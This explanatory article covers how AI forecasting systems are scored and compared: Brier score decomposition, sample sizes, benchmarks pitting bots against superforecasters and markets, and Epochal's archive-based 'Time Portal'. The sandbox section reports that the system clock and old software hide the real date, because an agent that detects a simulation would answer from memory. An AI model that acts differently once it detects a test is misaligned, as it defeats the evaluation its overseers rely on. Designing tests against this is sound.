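Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in the group that happened, averaged over all questions. Lower is better, despite the name, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets zero. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged the same way. It is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the overall share of events that happened, so it depends only on the questions.

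The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the answer to 60 of 200 questions is yes. Some forecasters can pick out a group of 50 questions that includes 45 of those 60.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on all 200 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 on all 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 on the 50, 0.2 on the 150 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
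| 0.9 on the 50, 0.1 on the 150 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The forecasters in the last two rows know equally well which events are likely. The one who says 0.6 and 0.2 is too timid, and anyone with a record of past results could fix that by replacing every 0.6 with 0.9 and every 0.2 with 0.1. Nobody can do the same for the forecaster who says 0.3 for every event, because those answers contain no information about which events are likely.

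Calibration alone can even favour the less useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals electing one of their number pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts come true, but has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

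Murphy's method needs many forecasts in each group. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group holds only one question, and the share of yes outcomes in it is 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its highest possible value, which equals uncertainty, even if the forecaster picked the probabilities at random. Analysts therefore group forecasts into bands, such as 60% to 70%, but they still need enough questions in each band.

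### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a test has a true chance of 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7 each time and another says 0.6. When an event happens, the better forecaster's penalty is 0.09 and the other's is 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When an event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.36, so the better forecaster loses 0.13. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question.

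The standard deviation of this advantage, which measures how much it typically varies from one question to the next, is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, about nine times the advantage. Averaging over *N* independent questions reduces the variation to 0.092 ÷ √*N*, known as the standard error. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors, and the advantage of 0.01 reaches that threshold when *N* is about 336.

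Even with 336 questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score about 2% of the time. The measured gap between the scores also varies with luck, so it reaches the threshold in only about half of tests of this size. A test needs about 680 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching it. Epochal's published test, which was not designed to rank forecasters, had 347.

These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If they answered different questions of the same kind, each would need about 1,680 to reach the two-standard-error mark, because one set might by chance include more events that happen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing AI models question by question wherever possible.

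According to MacKay, the standard error of the gap between two Brier scores is at most the typical difference between the two sets of forecasts, divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compares AI agents with market prices on 54 questions. If an agent typically differs from the price by 0.1, two standard errors could be as much as 0.027, so luck could easily explain a smaller gap. MacKay won a World Cup prediction contest at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, and used the same reasoning to conclude that he had probably been lucky.

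Luck matters even more when many forecasters compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. When one contestant was typically off by 10 percentage points and another by 15, the more accurate one scored better 78% of the time. But when the contestants ranged from perfect to off by 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones had scattered errors, and among so many of them, a few were wrong in directions that happened to improve their scores. The effect weakened when nobody was close to perfect, and Aldous says that his assumption of independent errors is unrealistic. Still, if the leaders in a table of many AI forecasters are only a few thousandths apart, the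 table is weak evidence of which is best.

### When one event settles many questions

Real questions often share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the answers, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won the presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner correctly would do well on all of them.

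Survey researchers have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish. If *n* questions fall into clusters of *m*, and scores within a cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, the questions carry as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take 10,000 questions in 100 clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 10,000 questions are worth about 917. Writing ten times as many questions about the same 100 events barely helps. The total rises to 100,000, but the divisor rises to 100.9, and the questions are worth about 991. No number of extra questions could take the figure past 1,000. New events would.

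Even a correlation of 0.1 between questions can make a score much less precise. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the true standard error was about three times the figure calculated by assuming the questions were independent. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, tripling it is like losing eight-ninths of the questions.

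Sometimes more questions do not help. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that affects thousands of events. Each event has a two-thirds chance of happening after heads and a one-third chance after tails. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should say 50% for every event, which always scores 0.25. Always saying two-thirds scores about 0.22 after heads but 0.33 after tails, which is worse on average. But with enough questions, the forecaster who says 50% will almost certainly lose to someone who always says two-thirds if the coin landed heads, or to someone who always says one-third if it landed tails.

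This is a problem for learning from the past, because the world has only one history. About 11,300 days have passed since the end of 1995, the date in Epochal's publicity picture. To train on tens of millions of past days, a model will have to revisit the same days many times with different questions. That period includes eight American presidential elections and one Covid-19 pandemic. A model that practised on 10,000 questions about 2020 would get thousands of rewards for expecting cancelled events and closed borders, all because of one pandemic. It might become too ready to predict another pandemic. Practising only on 2019 could have the opposite effect.

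A broad archive does help with events that are mostly unrelated, such as a court case in Ohio, rainfall in Lisbon and a football match in Brazil. From thousands of these, a model could learn how often official deadlines slip or how quickly rumours fade. It has far fewer examples of financial crises and pandemics, where good forecasts might be worth the most. For testing, Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that a single election can't decide the result in all of them. A developer could likewise train a model on some periods and check it on others that had different surprises.

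### Comparing scores from different questions

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains one day in ten gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Saying 50% every day in a place where it rains half the days takes just as little effort but scores 0.25. A skilled forecaster in the rainier place could score 0.15 and still look worse than the first forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

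In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) show how much a forecasting score depends on the questions. They gave several older Claude models resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search. On questions from after the training cutoffs, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). Giving every question the overall frequency of yes would have scored about 0.216, so at least half of the models' apparent advantage required no knowledge of any individual event. The subject also affected scores more than the choice of model did. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport, while the biggest gap between two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009.

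The mix of easy and hard questions can reverse a ranking. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events scores about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better average score, although a government worried about disasters would probably prefer the first.

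Statisticians have tried to correct for the difficulty of questions. One method divides a forecaster's improvement over a simple baseline by the most improvement possible, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting skill scores are generally not proper. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the benchmark ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score and adds back the average difficulty. A score of 0.20 on a question with an estimated difficulty of 0.25 becomes 0.10 if the average is 0.15. Errors in the difficulty estimate therefore carry over into the adjusted score.

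Models can be scored on different questions even within one benchmark. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some of the political questions that Wang and colleagues asked, so their scores cover only the questions they answered. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) handles gaps like these by subtracting the average score of all the systems on each question from each system's score on that question.

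#### What a market baseline adds

A market price offers another way to allow for difficulty, because traders also do worse on hard questions. *Foresight Arena* subtracts an agent's Brier score from the market's on the same questions. If the price was 0.60, the agent said 0.80 and the event happened, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the price always scores zero. A heavily traded market is usually well calibrated, so an agent can beat it by a wide margin only through better resolution, which means distinguishing more likely from less likely events that have the same price.

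The remaining differences are small, however. *Foresight Arena* predicts that good agents will beat the market by 0.01 to 0.03 at most. Detecting an edge of 0.01 would take 1,392 independent forecasts, if each event has a 50% chance and the agent's forecasts typically differ from the market price by 0.15. Detecting an edge of 0.02 would take 348.

Beating the market price on the Brier score is also different from making money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a contract price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, and one who says 90% has 0.33, both worse than the market's 0.25. But the forecaster who says 90% buys the contract and gains 10 cents on average, while the one who says 45% bets against the event and loses 10 cents on average. Expected profit here depends on whether the forecast is on the same side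 of the price as the true chance, however exaggerated the forecast is.

### Who chooses the questions

Prediction markets list what their users want to bet on. Paleka and colleagues found that Polymarket's questions were weighted towards sport and cryptocurrency prices. Manifold, where people bet play money, was full of personal questions, such as whether the author will go to the gym. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. A high score there might mostly reflect skill at predicting whether one month will be more violent than the months before it. Epochal's test took its questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, so it covers the topics that traders there want to bet on.

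Questions that a program writes from old news have a different bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One such question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the wording reveals that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from the same collection, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

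Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by setting thresholds with a fixed rule, so nobody can choose a threshold to suit the outcome. For example, they ask whether British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. A rule like this works well for regular statistics but less well for one-off events, where someone still has to decide what to ask.

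To train a model on past days, Epochal would need far more practice questions than people could write by hand. If one program generated them all, the model might learn patterns specific to that program's questions, which would raise its score on a test from the same program without making it better at forecasting. A fairer test would use questions that other people wrote before the events, without knowing how the model was trained.

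## How AI forecasters compare with people and markets

Several organisations test AI forecasters on questions that outsiders wrote before the events. By December 2026 the best systems forecast better than the public and about as well as superforecasters. There is much less evidence that their forecasts contain information not already reflected in the prices of a busy prediction market. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the next.

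Language models were far less accurate than human crowds on Autocast, a 2022 collection of tournament questions paired with dated news articles. Halawi and colleagues showed that by 2024 the models were nearly as accurate as the crowds.

### How an agent makes a forecast

In early 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. One question was whether OpenAI would file the first formal paperwork for a stock market listing before 15 March. A bot would usually start by splitting a question like this into smaller ones, such as whether the company has hired banks, how long companies usually take to file after that, and whether its executives have named a date.

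Mantic, a London company that Toby Shevlane and Ben Day founded in 2024, works this way. According to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article credited to an AI agent, Mantic's system has several research agents work on the parts at the same time, then merges their findings into one probability. The system builds on other companies' models, including GPT-6 and Kimi K3, and some of its models have had extra training on forecasting tasks.

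AI forecasters then search for information. GreeneiBot2, which won the Metaculus tournament, used two news and research services and GPT-5's web search. It also took screenshots of the pages that the resolution rules linked to, which is sensible because the answer often depends on an official page. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent from the company Preseen that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says an agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

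The agent also needs a base rate (how often the event happens in comparable cases). Suppose companies in OpenAI's position file in about 5% of months. The chance of a filing within two months is then 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With two weeks left, it is about 2.5%. News of an imminent filing would raise that figure, but an agent that starts from the news alone can easily fail to account for how often announced plans are delayed.

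Metaculus builds this caution into the standard prompt for its bots. It asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer. It also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents and tests other companies' models, found similar caution in Claude Opus 5. Most of the wins FutureSearch examined came from correctly doubting that something would happen before a deadline.

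A model can give a different answer each time it runs, so developers often run it several times and combine the answers. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 8%, 9% and 30%, the average is 11.4%, but the median, which the outlier barely affects, is 8%. Repeated runs of the same model have limited benefit because they tend to share the same mistakes. Kish's formula for questions that share a cause also applies to these runs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten runs reduces the expected squared error to 64% of a single run's, and a thousand runs can't reduce it below 60%. With a correlation of 0.3, ten runs reduce it to 37%. This is why nostreambot, the best open-source entry in the Metaculus tournament, combines models from different companies. Its developer included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate less with those of the other models.

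The last step is to adjust the combined forecast. Cassi, one of the strongest systems, has another language model read the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produce the final one. Averages tend to be too close to 50%, so developers can also move the forecast further from 50%, for example by raising the odds to a power. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and raising 4 to the power 1.5 gives 8 to 1, or 89%. The developer has to choose the power by checking past forecasts against their outcomes. If it is too high, the forecasts become overconfident.

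Results from FutureX, a live benchmark that regularly gives agents new questions, help show how much an agent system adds to the model inside it. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists five agent systems built on the same model, GPT-5.4. The best, Milkyway, scored 60.9 overall and the worst scored 45.3 (higher is better). Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the systems used it, or from luck.

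Results from Metaculus's own bots support the same conclusion. These simple programs give a model some news and the standard prompt. One of them won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. After surveying 39 developers about an earlier tournament, Metaculus concluded that the design of the program around the model matters much more once everyone uses frontier models.

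The choice of search tool seems to matter less than other parts of the design, though. When Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model and different search tools, it found no difference in accuracy that luck couldn't explain. Hobbyists and students made seven of the ten best bots that spring, so good design doesn't seem to require a large company. Well-designed bots are a strong rival to Epochal's approach, so to show that replaying the past is worth the cost, the company would have to beat a good agent built on an ordinary frontier model, as well as the bare model.

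### ForecastBench and the 2024 superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems directly with superforecasters, using two kinds of question. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and many concern one-off events. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated figures on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Systems forecast before anyone knows the outcomes, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answers in training. Developers who enter the tournament leaderboard may use any tools and combine any number of models.

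In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi came closest. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. The figures for entries from Google DeepMind and from xAI, where Epochal's founders used to work, were between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't show it, because a difference that is hard to detect may still exist.

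The bigger problem is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute uses ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. As a simplified example, suppose a reference model had a Brier score of 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on a later set. The later set looks 0.03 easier, so superforecasters who scored 0.10 in 2024 would get an estimated 0.07 on it. But if the questions became easier only for machines, that estimate would be too good, and the real superforecasters would be further behind than the leaderboard suggests. The opposite would be true if the questions became easier only for people.

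*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison because developers keep improving their AI systems while the human score stays frozen. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also concedes that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

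Results have also differed between the two kinds of question. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on an early leaderboard that uses only those questions. AI systems should do well on dataset questions, since they can look up long runs of figures and calculate how often they rise or fall. On market questions, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi had moved slightly ahead of them on these questions too.

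Some forecasts of when AI would catch up have therefore quickly become outdated. In July Alexander extended a trend line and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 against 36 for top professionals, which implied parity around January 2027. He doubted this estimate because he had assumed the best agents were nine months ahead of bare models, and several people in the field thought the lead was larger. Some superforecasters also told him they were no longer confident of beating the bots. By October, Eclibra put the best agents on ForecastBench at 68.9 and the median superforecaster forecast at 68.5, a gap too small to mean much given the 2024 baseline.

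### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids relying on a fixed human baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions about events due by May, in fields from health to space. Their developers could use any models and tools, and competed for $50,000. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

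Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with the team of ten Pros. It picked the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer. This was a good precaution, because if it had picked them by their results on the shared questions, some would have made the team by getting lucky on the questions used to compare the teams.

The comparison uses a version of the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

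100 × ln(*b* ÷ *h*),

where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability the Pros gave. A score of zero means that both teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The table combines the results in Metaculus's report on the second quarter of 2025 and its spring 2026 report with those from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which came out on 1 December.

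| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.3, the difference is about 0.3%. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, but most of the gap disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from luck.

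The bots did slightly worse against the Pros individually than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The best bot was therefore behind the best Pros even when the teams were nearly level. One possible explanation is that the bots made more varied mistakes, which cancelled out when Metaculus combined their forecasts. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

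Adding more bots eventually makes a team worse. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.3 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Combining forecasts reduces scattered errors, but it can't make up for adding many less accurate forecasters.

### Did Mantic beat every human?

The strongest claim about AI forecasting in 2026 is about a different Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which people and bots compete individually. Eclibra reports that Mantic won the summer 2026 Cup, ahead of 676 entrants who forecast about 60 events. 雷峰网 writes that in 2026 Mantic became the first AI system to beat all human contestants in an international forecasting contest.

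De Neufville published a leaderboard from 20 August, when the Cup was still running, with Mantic in fifth place on 533 points. Another bot, laertes, led with 661, followed by two people with 621 and 588, and then Cassi. Mantic could have overtaken them all as the remaining questions resolved, so the leaderboard doesn't disprove the report that it won. But both accounts of the win are secondhand, and only Metaculus's final standings can settle it. Eclibra's headline also wrongly describes all 676 entrants as superforecasters, while its text says only that professional forecasters were among them.

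Even a confirmed win would be weaker evidence than it sounds. With hundreds of entrants and about 60 questions, luck strongly affects who comes first. De Neufville compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. When Metaculus ranked individual Pros and bots together in the spring comparison on 99 questions, Mantic came 19th, behind all ten Pros and eight other bots. Mantic may have improved a great deal by the summer, but a single contest would be weak evidence of that.

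The snapshot does support the more modest claim that AI agents near the top of the table forecast comfortably better than the average person. Agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup at that point, including first. The people who enter such contests forecast in their spare time by choice, and they are probably better at it than most of the public.

### Can AI forecasters beat the market price?

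A market price is harder to beat, because a forecaster has to find information before the traders do. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, sums up the million-question study of crowd forecasts with "Can't beat that", which overstates the case because a calibrated price can still miss information.

On ForecastBench, systems are given the market price, so they can copy it or start from it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the performance of the benchmark's 527 forecasters with that price, as of 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did convincingly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly single out about 26 forecasters if all 527 were exactly as good as the market. The correction also makes a small but real advantage harder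 to detect.

A version of Cassi from May and the superforecaster median came closest, so their near-tie on market questions may not show much about forecasting skill. If two forecasters start from the same price and change it only slightly, they will get similar scores even if one has much better judgement.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can also improve the market's forecast. Suppose the price is typically 10 percentage points away from the true chance and a model is typically 15 points away. The avoidable part of the Brier score is then 0.0100 for the price and 0.0225 for the model. If their errors are unrelated, a blend of 70% price and 30% model reduces it to about 0.0069, because the model adds information that the price lacks. If the model's forecast is instead just the price plus random errors, giving it any weight makes the blend less accurate than the price alone.

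*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from Vaticinus Research, measures how much information frontier models add to a heavily traded market price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, the amount stayed near zero, and larger models did not add more. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the preprint's standard required. Their result comes from the only round for which ForecastBench has released human forecasts, so good forecasts on a few questions could have raised it a lot.

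This result is compatible with superforecasters failing to beat the price outright in Dominus's test, since a forecast can add information to the price without being more accurate on its own. It also suggests that superforecasters may know something traders have missed, while forecasts from AI models with similar scores mostly repeat information already in the price. The preprint predates the strongest systems of late 2026, so it can't show whether their forecasts add new information.

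Many customers don't need a forecaster that beats the market. A manufacturer that wants to know whether a supplier will miss a delivery has no market to consult, so an agent as good as a superforecaster would be valuable. An investor can already see the market price for free and needs information that the price doesn't reflect. Epochal's talk of superhuman forecasting could apply to either customer, but the investor would need much stronger evidence.

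### Live tests and replayed ones

Live benchmarks are slow to produce results. A system doesn't appear on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard until 50 days after its developer submits it. Metaculus's spring questions opened in January, and some did not resolve until May. By the time a season's results come out, AI companies have often released newer models. To get results faster, Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of shorter tournaments with automated questions, but it expects those results to be somewhat noisier.

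FutureX sorts its live questions into four levels of difficulty, from choices among a few options to open-ended questions about fast-changing situations. From easiest to hardest, the levels make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score. The March 2026 scores compare AI systems with one another, so they can show which design works best but not whether any system would beat a good human forecaster.

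Prophet Arena, the University of Chicago benchmark, also uses live events from prediction markets. It gives every model the same collected news and market data, so differences in their forecasts can't come from better search tools. This makes it more useful for comparing models than for comparing complete agents, which normally have to find the news themselves. Its forecasts are most naturally compared with the market price, since it has no panel of superforecasters.

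FutureSearch's Bench to the Future uses questions that have already resolved, and agents search a stored collection of web pages from before the outcome. A developer can therefore test a new model in an afternoon and compare two versions of an agent on identical questions with identical sources. Developers can't repeat a test this way on a live benchmark, because the news will have changed.

Models tested on replayed questions may already know what happened. When FutureSearch evaluated models on replayed questions about spring 2026, it checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches and found no terms that had become relevant only after the forecasting date. But it couldn't rule out that models with later training cutoffs searched more precisely because they knew more about the news of the period, even if they didn't know the outcomes. The cutoffs ranged from June 2025 to May 2026, so a newer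 model might score higher without being a better forecaster. Replayed tests are best for choosing between designs that use the same model, while claims to have beaten people or markets should be tested on live questions.

### Where AI forecasters still lag

The bots' weakest results against the Pros come from multiple-choice questions. In spring 2026 the Metaculus bot team scored −5.0 on these, −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and +3.5 on numeric questions. Multiple choice was also the bots' worst type in the first two quarters of 2025, when they were much further behind. But there were only nine multiple-choice questions in spring 2026, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the differences.

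FutureX shows a steeper drop as the questions become harder. Milkyway scored 82 on the second level but 46 on the fourth. Some of the drop would occur whatever the forecaster's ability, because an open-ended question about a volatile situation offers many more ways to be wrong. Without a human score on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much better anyone could have done.

De Neufville notes that agents sometimes can't read web pages that people can, especially those that rely on JavaScript. He expects developers to fix this fairly easily. He is less sure how easily they can stop agents from misusing probability, trusting their own reasoning too much or missing connections that other forecasters would make, although he notes that people do all of these things too. He used to think, much as Epochal's founders do, that AI's lack of lived experience would hold it back. He now considers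 judgement based on experience less important, because people often rely on it only when a proper analysis would take too long, and an agent has time to do the analysis.

These benchmarks provide little evidence of how well AI can forecast the distant future. ForecastBench's questions extend at most one year ahead, according to Eclibra, and most of the Metaculus questions resolve within months. A company deciding whether to build a factory needs forecasts for the next ten years. An agent that is excellent at predicting whether a regulator will act by June may have no special skill at forecasting that far ahead, and any live test of that skill would take a decade.

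Numerical time-series models, such as TimesFM and TimeGPT, belong in a separate comparison because they only extend a series of past numbers. If such a model gives a range of possible values, the share of that range above a threshold can serve as a forecast. This could work well for some of ForecastBench's dataset questions, such as whether a share price will be higher next month. But whether OpenAI will file for a listing by March depends on news and on the exact wording of the question, and there is no useful series of past numbers to extend. An agent could use a time-series model as one of its tools.

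Epochal has offered evidence about its practice environment, but no result yet for a forecaster of its own that could be compared with these. In its 347-question test, the errors of live and replayed forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. This does not measure accuracy, because a poor forecaster that repeated its errors exactly would score 1. Neither 雷峰网 nor Constantin reports a Brier score for the agents in the test or a comparison with superforecasters or market prices.

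## How Time Portal shows an agent the web of a past date

Epochal's correlation of 0.98 comes from replaying forecasts that were only a few weeks old. Whether a replay of 2008 or 1998 would be as faithful depends on how Time Portal restricts what an agent can see and how much of the old web it holds.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer gives an agent the web as it was at noon in New York on Sunday, 14 September 2008, and asks whether the investment bank Lehman Brothers will file for bankruptcy by the end of the month. Lehman filed early the next morning. According to Faisal's *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (2026), the developer can connect the agent through a command-line tool, Rust and Python clients, or an MCP server, which follows a common standard for connecting tools to language models. Each request carries the chosen time in a header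 named Accept-Datetime, according to Eclibra's *Epochal* (2026). Public web archives already use the same header.

The agent starts with a search, perhaps for "Lehman Brothers buyer", and gets a list of pages that existed by noon that Sunday. 雷峰网 compares this part of Time Portal to a Google that stopped at one moment in history. The agent then asks to read one of the pages, such as a newspaper's front page.

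The archive may hold many copies of that front page. Suppose the requested time is noon, and a crawler copied the page at 11:20 and again 72 seconds after noon. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, returns the copy nearest to the requested time, even if it was made afterward, so it returns the second copy. Time Portal returns the latest copy made at or before the requested time, which is the 11:20 one. If every copy was made after the requested time, Time Portal reports that it can't find the page.

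The 72-second figure comes from Epochal's own demonstration. 量子位 points out that 72 seconds is long enough to reveal the result of a lottery draw or breaking news. The Wayback Machine's looser rule suits people who browse it, because they seldom mind if a page is off by a few hours or even days.

The strict rule means the agent can see an out-of-date page. A person with a browser would have seen the front page as it stood at noon, but the agent sees it as it stood 40 minutes earlier. If the last copy dated from 3 September, the agent would miss eleven days of news about Lehman. An agent inside Time Portal therefore tends to know somewhat less than a well-informed person did at the time, especially about sites that crawlers rarely visited. For training, stale news is better than news from the future, because stale news makes forecasting harder, but with news from the future the model would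 learn to look for the answer instead of estimating it.

#### The sandbox

The agent may also need to calculate something, such as how often banks failed after their shares fell as far as Lehman's. For this, Time Portal provides a sandbox, a small virtual machine that runs Linux and has no direct connection to today's internet. 雷峰网 describes four layers of protection. Epochal changes the system clock, so the command "date" returns the chosen day. It starts the machine with the version of Ubuntu, a common kind of Linux, that people used then, along with the matching libraries and tools. It sets the sources the agent can install software from back to the same date. It also sends all network traffic through a gateway, so a program that tries to download a page gets the archived copy.

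In the Lehman example, the agent should be using Ubuntu 8.04, which came out in April 2008. If it writes a script to download Lehman's share price, the gateway should supply the latest copy from before noon on Sunday. The gateway also has to handle websites' security certificates, because a computer with its clock set to 2008 normally rejects certificates that date from 2026, and most encrypted connections would otherwise fail.

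Some of this is ordinary protection against search leakage, meaning later information that reaches the forecaster through pages or tools. A software package released in 2015 can contain a list of bank failures, and a live web page can contain the answer. The clock and the old version of Ubuntu are there to hide the real date. 雷峰网 explains that an agent that notices the real date will realise it is in a simulation and answer from memory. Constantin also reports that the sandbox matches the chosen date so that agents can't detect the simulation.

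It is hard to set a virtual machine back to 1998, because Ubuntu first came out in October 2004 and the package manager npm, which 雷峰网 lists among the tools that Epochal sets back, dates from 2010. An agent in 1998 therefore has to use either older software, which Epochal could supply, or tools that didn't exist yet. Nobody in 1998 had a language model that could search the web, so a capable model could work out from its own existence that the date is false. Setting back the machine may prevent accidental reminders of the real date, but the model still has its knowledge of later events.

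An archive also can't reproduce everything a live website does. A person in 2008 could type a company's name into a regulator's search box and get every document the company had filed. An archive can return that results page only if a crawler made the same search at the time. Pages behind a login or a subscription raise the same problem. An agent that depends on databases will therefore do worse when browsing a past date than one that mostly reads news.

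### Why a date filter is not enough

Developers can replay the past much more easily by using an ordinary search engine and asking only for results from before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues list this as a pitfall of testing language models on past events, because information from after that date can get through the filter.

The most obvious leak comes from pages that change after publication, because a filter on publication dates still gives the agent the current version. Suppose a newspaper published an article about Lehman's search for a buyer on 12 September 2008, and an editor added a note four days later that the bank had collapsed. The article still carries its original date, so the filter lets it through with the answer in it. Even an unedited article may appear beside the site's latest headlines or above readers' comments from the following week.

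The order of the results can also reveal the answer. Search engines rank pages partly by how many links and clicks they get, and both counts keep growing after the event. Articles about Lehman from early September 2008 have since attracted far more attention than articles about banks that survived. Suppose four banks look equally shaky, so each has a 25% chance of being the one that fails. If today's search engine puts the bank that failed at the top 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, an agent that knows this should raise its forecast for the top-ranked bank from 25% to 80%, even if it reads nothing written after the chosen date.

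The ranking can help an agent even if the agent doesn't reason this out. If most of the articles it finds are about Lehman, and most of those are about Lehman's troubles, it will probably give Lehman a higher chance of failing. The person testing the agent may then check every page, find nothing later than 14 September, and conclude that the test was clean.

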